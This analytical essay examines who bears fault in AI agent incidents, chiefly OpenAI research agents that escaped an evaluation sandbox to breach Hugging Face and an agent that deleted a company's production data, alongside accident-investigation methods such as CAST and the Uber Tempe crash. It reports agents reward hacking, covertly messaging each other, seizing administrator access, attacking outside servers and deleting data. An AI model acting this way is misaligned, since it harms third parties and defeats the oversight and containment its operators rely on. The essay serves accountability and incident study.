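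OpenAI divides its lessons into a chapter on security and a chapter on alignment. The security chapter warns that models can now find and combine unknown flaws, that human attackers will copy the method, and that defences must therefore overlap without depending on each other. The alignment chapter covers cheating for reward, persistence and communication between agents. Its last lesson is that the safeguards on OpenAI's products would have caught the incident, and it includes a re-test in which the production harness made attacks far rarer. By the definitions used here, that is a finding about the harness. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* said the report described a failure of alignment as much as of security. That matches the two chapters, but the alignment chapter is not wholly about the model.

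OpenAI's handling of IM1 is perhaps stronger evidence for this view. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used this family of models and locked away the weights, and two days later it stopped all training and use of IM1 and of models derived from it. If OpenAI had thought the sandbox was the whole problem, it could have moved IM1 to a better one. But it may also have been preserving evidence, or just being careful.

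### How far the disposition travels

When the package service was rebuilt, OpenAI closed the known routes, but agents found new ones within two days. This suggests that a patch leaves the model's disposition in place, although the agents may also have learned something specific to that service, because OpenAI had trained these IM1 agents during the weeks when the first message board was running. They could also still reach the rebuilt service. OpenAI later removed it from the sandboxes, so no model can use that route, however persistent it is.

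A better test keeps the environment the same and changes the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, came close to this in July 2026, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. It had deliberately left internet access on, so no agent needed to escape from anything. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, which puts the number of models at seven. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the number of runs for each of the two. Together these figures imply the following:

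| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The numbers are small, and some prompts contained errors, though the institute judged that the errors did not fully explain the behaviour. Even so, the table suggests that the model made a difference.

Anthropic's experience also supports this view. Claude models had reached real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline, and in July the company blamed the harness and its own operations more than the models' alignment. One of its grounds was that the models' reasoning described the targets as simulated. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that Anthropic concluded in September that this reasoning had been biased. When Anthropic reran the situations, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs. Newer models in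 the same situations did so in about 30%, which is less than half as often but still high.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, in 108 versions, and ran five current models from four companies on each. Differences between the versions' environments and tasks explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%. This suggests that the choice among those five models matters much less than the set-up.

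Models may contribute more than 2% of the harm, because the calculation measures only differences between the five models. A weakness that all five share would not affect the result, and all five caused harm in 18 of the versions. The five also do not represent every model. None of them caused harm in 51 versions, but older or weaker models did in 23 of these, in the same set-up. Something about the newer models had removed those mistakes, and better training is the obvious candidate.

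Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face case with a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran 70 agents and gave half of them a task that they could not finish alone. When the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help on it. When it listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted. Asking for help is very different from attacking a company, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the escape. But agents evidently did not need OpenAI's particular training runs to start using a channel that nobody had assigned to them.

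If so, the disposition extends beyond IM1. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR had also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that it could not measure the model's abilities with confidence, according to Nolan. Ethan Perez, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that no lab had a robust solution, Platformer reports. This is worse for customers, because changing supplier may reduce the risk without removing it. It also makes the argument less useful for explaining why one deployment failed when thousands of others using similar models did not.

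### Cause or symptom

People set up nearly everything that pushed the agents towards Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff wrote the graders that rewarded cheating, trained IM1 to persist, included tasks that may have had no solution and let the agents work on them for a very long time. One could therefore say that the model's behaviour was only a symptom of these decisions.

The criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid develop this objection using the sociologist Robert Merton's 1938 argument that when a society stresses a goal more than the legitimate means of reaching it, people invent means of their own. The agents had a heavily emphasised goal, and when their route to it was blocked, they found another. On this account the pressure came from the situation, and explaining what the agents did doesn't require assuming anything bad about their character. Lemieux and Abouzeid also object to the word "misalignment".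 They argue that it is the developer's term and confines the analysis to the developer's own domain, leaving out the software registries, platforms and victims whose defences also failed.

They are right about the history, and right that a report on alignment will tend to overlook other people's servers, but that doesn't make the disposition a mere symptom. Treating the underlying condition normally removes a symptom, whereas this disposition no longer depends on the faulty rewards that produced it. If OpenAI corrected every faulty grader tomorrow, IM1's weights would not change, and any agent built on IM1 would be just as likely to look for a way round the next obstacle.

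The impossible tasks and long running times exposed the disposition rather than creating it. Without the 198 unsolved problems, there would probably have been much less traffic on the message board, and perhaps no attack. But ordinary work is full of tasks that nobody can complete as written. The trouble in May began with a spreadsheet that linked to files the agent couldn't open, and the PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't match. Customers will go on setting impossible tasks by accident, even if evaluators remove them from tests.

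The model's disposition was a cause of the breach, because the agents would probably not have attacked without it, and it could cause harm elsewhere. It was not sufficient, since the agents also needed a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI is strengthening isolation and also making training changes that no customer could make to a closed model. It is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions on long tasks.

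If the fault lies in a disposition that came from training, the people to question are those who designed the training, so blaming the model gives its developer little excuse. In the Hugging Face case those people worked for the same company that ran the sandbox, so placing the fault in the model rather than the sandbox hardly affects which firm has to answer. In the PocketOS case it would matter a good deal, because the argument shifts attention from Crane, Cursor and Railway to Anthropic, which had no part in storing the token or designing the backups.

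## The view that the failure lies in how the company ran the system

OpenAI changed its description of the Hugging Face breach over the summer. In September 2026, it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue" but had since concluded that the cause was "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks." People who place the failure in the company see this change as a step backwards. They hold that a business running agents has to expect bad output and prepare for it, so an inquiry should ask how staff set up the system, what warnings they received and what they did about them.

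### The case against "rogue" and "misaligned"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that these words are wrong and can thwart investigations. In their view, a model's outputs come from human processes and decisions, and show no intent or knowledge of the machine's own. Agents may run for a long time without anyone approving each action, but people at OpenAI chose the goals and the limits. An investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did therefore accepts the company's preferred framing, in which the event looks novel and nobody could have anticipated it. They want investigators to start from design and management decisions instead.

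Their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) examines the breach in terms of "AI model hazards", which it defines as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held accountable". Despite the name, the definition doesn't mention a model's behaviour, so an alert that staff mishandle would qualify whatever the model was doing. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* uses "hazard" differently, to mean the probability of future harm. The CITP definition also makes accountability part of the failure, so it combines the questions of cause and liability.

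Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy lets the company avoid responsibility and advertise how powerful its models are. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the breach a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would like it described in the dry style of a crash report.

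The word "misaligned" could help even a company that trained the model itself, by suggesting that the failure was a surprise. If misalignment is an unsolved scientific problem that caught everyone out, failing to prevent the breach looks less careless. That is plausible, but it fits "rogue" better than "misaligned", which draws attention back to whoever trained the model. The vocabulary also hasn't stopped OpenAI from conceding operational faults, since it admits in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

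### What OpenAI's staff decided

Nguyen and colleagues describe "a 64-day sequence of operational failures" from 26 May to 29 July. Most of the facts come from OpenAI's technical report, but the critics' wording is often stronger than the report's.

OpenAI reports that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as instances of disallowed internet access. It doesn't say what the team made of this or whom it told. Nguyen and colleagues head their entry "Initial warning signs ignored" and add that the team took no action to shut anything down. The second claim is fair, because OpenAI reports no such action. "Ignored" is a guess, because the team might have passed on a warning that nobody acted on. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also goes beyond the report, since an earlier response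 might still have failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) is more forgiving and can see how a company might miss a tiny subset of its agents leaving each other messages in file names. But this team did notice, so his point can at most explain why it thought the matter minor.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Nguyen and colleagues call this "Monitoring alert overridden", which suggests that someone dismissed the alert without looking into it. OpenAI's account is arguably worse, because its staff had a largely correct diagnosis two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's servers and judged the situation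 tolerable. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but ExploitGym is a hacking test, so staff may have taken signs of hacking to mean the test was working.

The critics also assign the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to this date. Those figures come from METR and Redwood Research's study of 7 to 13 July, so they don't show what the on-call staff could have seen in June.

**5 to 7 July.** After the package service failed, a second alert led responders to an account that agents had created for themselves. The responders concluded that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. According to OpenAI, staff took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the routes they knew about and withdrew a credential that many research workloads had shared by design. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The cyber evaluations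 resumed on 7 July. Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI "deployed partial mitigations" and then chose to resume, which is accurate but omits the shutdown. The repair may have looked sound because three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but another attempt succeeded shortly after midnight on 8 July.

The critics' list omits their strongest evidence, which is OpenAI's statement in the report that the message board, and the significance of agents communicating, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." OpenAI's responders had identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the second alert, but the information apparently didn't reach the leaders who most needed it when work restarted.

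In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. He says a long task can create new risks as an agent acquires new capabilities, so each change should prompt a new decision about whether to continue. By that standard, the discovery that agents had administrator access called for such a decision about the evaluation, as well as a repair to the service.

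**19 to 29 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to its own agents. Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but "did not shut down the research models until July 23". They omit what OpenAI says it did in between:

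- Shortly after investigating the alert, it stopped the active ExploitGym evaluations.
- In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.
- Later that day, the company blocked ExploitGym from running at all and at first denied all research workloads outbound network access.

The company then shut down the internal research model IM1 and related models, a process that ended on 29 July when staff found one more version still running.

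The 64 days therefore run to the discovery of that last version. OpenAI had stopped the evaluations about nine days earlier. For Hugging Face, the more important interval is the 46 days from 26 May until agents first got into its production servers on 11 July. Nothing OpenAI did after 13 July could have prevented that intrusion, but its later steps still mattered to others and to OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

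Responders and their immediate leaders made all these decisions. Evidence about executives comes from a New York Times report of 29 September, part of which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Months before the breach, two employees e-mailed top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The workers said no new security protocols followed. The newspaper had seen messages, but the workers spoke anonymously.

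If the report is right, this was plainly a management decision about something that would probably have helped. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitoring but had focused it on internal coding work rather than on research, so the gap was largely in coverage, and managers could have closed it. It is less clear whether a page would have changed anything, since the June alert also reached a person in time.

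### Why the same output can be harmless or harmful

The critics cite an older argument for looking beyond the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an e-mail that lures the reader to a malicious web page. The e-mail might say only that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open a link. An honest colleague could send the same words. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model never sees when it writes the e-mail. A model could refuse all phishing e-mails only if it refused to write any e-mails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model,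 for instance in the software that scans incoming mail.

The surroundings matter even more with agents. If PocketOS's volume had held only test data, the model's output would have been identical, but deleting the volume would have been routine housekeeping. In ExploitGym, a working attack is the correct answer, though the same attack would be a break-in if it were run outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's preliminary re-test suggests that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they run in a production harness with its system prompt, the standing instructions that come with it. Like Wang and colleagues' result on set-ups, this supports Nguyen and colleagues' claim that there is no evidence these agents could not be controlled. But the prompt works by encouraging the model to stay within bounds, and a model has to be trained to respond to such encouragement,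 so the drop is partly a result of training.

The second step of the phishing argument, that the model lacks the information it would need to refuse, carries over less well to agents because they can often look things up. PocketOS's agent could have checked whether production used the volume, and some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this limit. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they wrote that the argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures, including accidents and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). The Hugging Face breach grew out of reward hacking, so the essay supports Nguyen and colleagues less than its title suggests.

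Cullen (2024) replied within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that aligning models was not useless.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their wider thesis that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives companies and governments several points at which to intervene. The Hugging Face breach is hard to reconcile with this thesis, because OpenAI never meant to release IM1 and the harm came from a test. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, accordingly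 want rules for development and testing themselves. One could defend the thesis by counting the test as a deployment, since OpenAI had connected the models to tools, credentials and a network. That seems reasonable, but then deployment can begin long before release, and a regulator who inspects only finished products will miss it.

### Why the agents attacked at all

Most of the decisions in the timeline concern agents that were already misbehaving, so they explain why OpenAI didn't stop the attack but not why the agents attempted it. MacCarthy and Beier call the company's procedures dangerously inadequate, but they see the key danger in alignment, which they regard as an unsolved technical problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that even the best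 engineers don't know how to prevent one.

Nguyen and colleagues answer that the outputs themselves result from human decisions. This is largely true at OpenAI, which designed the training itself, so the attempt can also be traced to the company, though to different people there. An inquiry that dealt only with the alerts of May, June and July would question the responders and leave the graders unchanged. The answer is also less useful to a company that buys its model from someone else and has no graders to correct.

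Toner's remark also supports the critics. If developers had long expected such an incident, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable. And if nobody knows how to train the tendency away, a company must either rely on containment and monitoring or not run these models. Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident" is probably too strong, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Still, OpenAI cut off outbound access on 20 July and later removed the package service from the sandboxes. It could have taken both steps on 27 June, though that would have halted research that needed software packages or web pages.

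So there were at least two failures, and OpenAI had a remedy available for one of them. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly attributes the danger to advanced capabilities combined with gaps in alignment and control. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* lists "AI failures" and "failures of human oversight" as separate routes to harm, and warns that working on models alone could neglect the second. The advice of 27 June is an example of what such work would miss.

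### Whether the company is too large a target

A boundary around the whole company creates a different difficulty. "OpenAI was careless" may be true, but it gives an engineer nothing to change. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this to some extent by listing particular decisions with dates. OpenAI's own plan shows that many of the faults were specific enough to correct:

| Before the breach | Correction that OpenAI reports |
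|---|---|
| Many research workloads shared one credential | Removed from new workloads on 5 and 6 July |
| On-call staff could let a run continue after finding real misconduct | Teams paged by the reasoning monitor should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Leaders did not know about the message board | A protocol, still in preparation, for which signs must go to which teams |
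| Monitoring of written reasoning focused on coding work | Extended to training and evaluation of frontier models |
| No company-wide tool for halting evaluations | In development |

The 30-minute rule would apparently have reversed the advice of 27 June if it had covered that alert. Responders had confirmed the activity was real, so they could not have called it a false positive. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests it was unclear in July who had that authority.

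None of these corrections changes the release schedule. If executives put speed ahead of monitoring, as the New York Times reported, the same pressure could weaken the new rules. Toner's proposals are better suited to that problem. She suggests testing companies' best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, and eventually placing resident examiners in AI companies, as is done in large banks. These examiners wouldn't be under pressure to launch a product. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes applying a legal category under which a company can owe compensation even if nobody proves a particular fault. That could help injured people, but engineers would still have to find out what to repair.

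It is also easier to blame "the company" when there is only one, as in the Hugging Face case. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS ran the agent, so this view would focus on the stored token and the old backup and largely leave out Anthropic. Nguyen and colleagues use broader wording, since they want investigators to examine the "entities that developed and deployed the system". That includes Anthropic and Anysphere, but arguably not Railway, whose API deleted the data but which neither developed nor deployed the agent.

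## How accident investigators and software engineers choose where to stop

Any failure can be traced one step further back. The PocketOS deletion leads back to a stored token, then to whoever stored it, and then perhaps to how Railway presented its token options. Accident investigators have to stop somewhere, and several have written about how they choose where.

### Stop rules

In a 1990 paper, *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators seldom state their rule for when to stop looking for causes. In practice, he wrote, they stop when the information runs out, when they reach an abnormal event familiar enough to be accepted as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to cure. His *Event analysis and the problem of causality* also describes the stop rule as "pragmatic".

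The cases so far include all three reasons for stopping. OpenAI hasn't explained why its on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, so outsiders have to stop there for lack of information. The OECD's summary of the PocketOS deletion stops at a familiar explanation, that the agent misread its task. Railway put most of its effort into its own API, where it had a fix available.

What counts as familiar or curable depends on who is looking, and Rasmussen expected an operator, a designer and a judge to reach different conclusions about the same accident. The stopping rule also depends on the aim. To explain an event, an investigator may only need to find the first abnormal step. To blame someone, the investigator needs to find a person who made an error while in control of their own actions. To prevent a repeat, the investigator can stop wherever a change would break the chain of events,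 even if nothing abnormal happened at that point.

In the invented case of the photo company, someone trying to explain the failure could stop at the condition that matched every address containing "test". Someone looking for a culprit would pass over that condition, since nobody can discipline a model, and stop at the engineer who had set `delete_accounts` to "allow". Someone trying to prevent a repeat might stop at the contractor's tool, which had no limit on deletions. The tool had worked that way for two years, and it ran as written on the day of the failure.

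### Causes above the operator

The British psychologist James Reason gave investigators a reason to look beyond the person nearest the accident. In his 1990 book *Human Error*, he distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures are the errors and violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots and control-room staff, and their effects appear almost at once. Latent failures come from designers, managers and maintenance planners, and can lie dormant for years until an active failure combines with them. At PocketOS, the stored token, the API without a delay and the three-month-old backup were all latent failures before the agent started its task.

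Reason (1997) also explained why organisations keep focusing on the people at the "sharp end". Writing another procedure or retraining the culprit may not make the next accident less likely, but it reduces anxiety because managers can show that they are doing something.

Investigators who use Reason's scheme still look for failures, but higher up. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks this misses accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as a matter of control. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is built from feedback loops. In each loop a controller, either a person or a program, acts on a process and receives information back. It decides what to do using a process model, which is its picture of the process's state. If that picture is wrong, the controller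 can do something dangerous even though nothing has broken. The loops are layered, so operators control the plant, managers control the operators and regulators oversee the managers.

Analysts use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to apply this model to an accident. They draw the control structure as it stood at the time, up to and including the regulator. They then ask what each controller was responsible for, what it did or didn't do, how it understood the situation, and why its action seemed sensible. Finally, they look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or unreviewed changes.

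Leveson analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. A protective system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, although the protective devices had all worked as designed.

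The operators had added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and Leveson says most accident reports would call this human failure and stop. She goes on to ask what they knew. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant, their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising, and everyone believed that ethylbenzene couldn't react with the catalyst. That had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had retested it. At the top of the diagram, government inspectors had mainly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper.

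The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern fairly well. Railway's API carried out a valid command, so an investigator looking for broken parts would find little wrong with the API. A CAST analyst would ask why the agent was wrong about the volume, and why nothing corrected the error before the command took effect.

### The blameless post-mortem

Software companies took up part of this tradition. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, described their practice in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. Teams decide in advance which events need a post-mortem, including any loss of data and any outage that users notice beyond a set threshold. Someone writes up the timeline, impact, causes and follow-up tasks, and experienced engineers review the draft. The writer must identify contributing causes without accusing a person or team, and must assume that everyone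 meant well and acted reasonably on what they knew. Post-mortems avoid blame because engineers who expect punishment will hide what they did, and because a company can change its systems more reliably than it can change people.

A blameless post-mortem still has to say exactly what people did. If an engineer's command deleted a database, it has to report the command and what the engineer expected it to do. John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote in 2012 that engineers who escape punishment owe their colleagues a detailed account in return. Teams are also still responsible for the repairs, so each repair task at Google has a named owner. Good intentions are assumed at the start, but that assumption doesn't protect someone who committed sabotage.

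Reason's 1997 book describes the substitution test, a useful check for the cases in between. The test is whether another person with the same training, in the same position, would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing this person achieves little. With agents, researchers can run the test literally by putting a different model in the same set-up. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, changing the model made much less difference than changing the set-up.

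A post-mortem of this kind tends not to look beyond the company, because every task needs an owner. A Google team can assign work to another Google team. PocketOS can keep its own backups and restrict its tokens, but it can't assign a task to Railway or Anthropic. The customer therefore ends up treating a supplier's model much as Google's engineers treat a colleague, assuming that it will occasionally make mistakes and that the rest of the system must tolerate them. That is sensible for the customer, but if every customer does it, nobody outside the supplier is investigating why the model behaves as it does.

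### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Most of what follows comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

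The shortest inquiry would end with Vasquez. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

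Another inquiry could end with the software. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before settling briefly on "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one, although she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her the goal of crossing the road, because Uber's engineers had allowed that goal only for pedestrians near a crosswalk.

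The system detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, in case the alarm was false. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, leaving any further action to the operator.

The classification errors probably mattered more than the braking limits. Under those limits, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed of 45 miles per hour. It was roughly 48 metres from Herzberg when the software first labelled her a bicycle, so it could barely have stopped in time if the software had detected then that she was crossing.

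The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. This was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but when Thatcham Research in Britain restaged the crash with a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which commands took priority.

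These choices came from the way Uber managed testing. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division and no one whose only job was safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks they did make caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The company also trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing between crosswalks, so it knew about the risk that its software didn't allow for.

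An inquiry could go further, to the government. Arizona had no process for judging the safety of a test programme before approving it, and the federal road-safety regulator invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require them to.

The NTSB said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

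Its recommendations have a different emphasis. All six went to organisations: two to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. A reader who saw only the probable cause would think the remedy was a more careful operator. The changes that followed, or that the NTSB asked for, were spread over every level:

| Possible stopping point | Change made or recommended after the crash |
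|---|---|
| Operator | Uber went back to two people per car and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away |
| Classification software | Uber's system now keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, and allows for people crossing anywhere |
| Disabled Volvo braking | Stays on while Uber's system drives |
| Uber's management | A separate safety department; the NTSB asked Uber to finish building a full safety management system |
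| State and federal oversight | The NTSB asked Arizona to have experts review each application before testing, and the federal regulator to make safety assessments compulsory |

Prosecutors used a narrower boundary. In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That November, Insurance Journal (2019) reported that another county's prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the driver. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

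### The moral crumple zone

Two years before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had only limited control over what the system did. Someone in Vasquez's position can become one. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

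Vasquez is an imperfect example because she could have braked at any moment, and streaming a show while supervising a test car was a serious lapse. But the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed and disabled the Volvo system that might have braked, and its own software gave no alert when it began holding back the brakes. There were 18 known cases of operators using their phones, though these don't give a rate, because supervisors mostly checked after someone had reported a problem. It was reasonable to blame Vasquez for something, but it is harder to defend the fact that she alone faced criminal charges for a crash with so many contributing causes.

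People who approve an agent's actions can end up in a similar position, as Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage suggests. An employee who approves hundreds of commands a day formally controls each one, but how much real control they have depends on whether the approval screen shows what a command will destroy and whether they have time to read it.

### Adapting the methods to agents

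Ezell and colleagues adapted this tradition to AI agents in 2025, drawing on methods for analysing human error in fields such as aviation. They sort causes into three categories:

- System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, and include the task, the tools and the information available.
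- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They come closest to the harm, and the other two kinds of factor give rise to them.

"Cognitive" here refers to visible faults in an agent's output or behaviour and doesn't imply a humanlike mind. In the PocketOS case, a harness that ran the command despite written rules would be a system factor. The mismatched credential and the token with excessive permissions would be contextual factors, and treating a production volume as part of staging would be an error of understanding.

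Ezell and colleagues link each category to the evidence an investigator would need, and distinguish what should go into an incident report from what firms should keep in case someone asks:

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the harness, with times and identifiers |
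| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Records of training and design, logs of changes, and a secure way to examine the same version |
| Tool information | What each tool is, what it can do and what access it requires | Each call and response, any errors, the tool's state before and after, and how the agent got access |

Such records would have settled some of the argument over PocketOS, including whether anyone approved the command.

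Ezell and colleagues used a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, as their case study. Researchers reported in 2025 that the flaw let a malicious e-mail make Copilot disclose confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could suggest a factor in each category, but couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hostile instructions or had recognised them and complied anyway. The first failure would call for better detection, while the second points towards training.

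The framework is weaker on management. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences, but their framework has no equivalent category. It would cover OpenAI's graders and sandbox well enough, but it has no obvious place for the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June, or for executives who reportedly put release dates ahead of monitoring. Someone who used the three categories as a checklist could miss the level at which Leveson expects prevention to help most. Ezell and colleagues say their lists are incomplete, so an investigator could add a category.

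The older methods also relied on repeatable behaviour, which agents lack. Uber could run a later version of its software on a simulation of the Tempe crash and report that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A language model's output usually varies between runs, even with the same input. Ezell and colleagues therefore want firms to record the model version and the settings that control this variation. Even then, an investigator may need many reruns to measure how often a behaviour occurs, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5. That rate is good evidence of how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't explain why a particular run went wrong. Researchers are still working on software that searches an agent's logs for the decisive step.

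Investigators may also lack access to the system. The NTSB, a federal agency with a mandate from Congress, obtained detailed data from Uber and simulations from Volvo. PocketOS could not inspect Claude's internals, and an outside investigator would have needed Anthropic's cooperation. Ezell and colleagues suggest that, in serious cases, developers admit investigators on site or give them special interfaces to the model. They acknowledge that, without regulation, most of this would be voluntary for firms.

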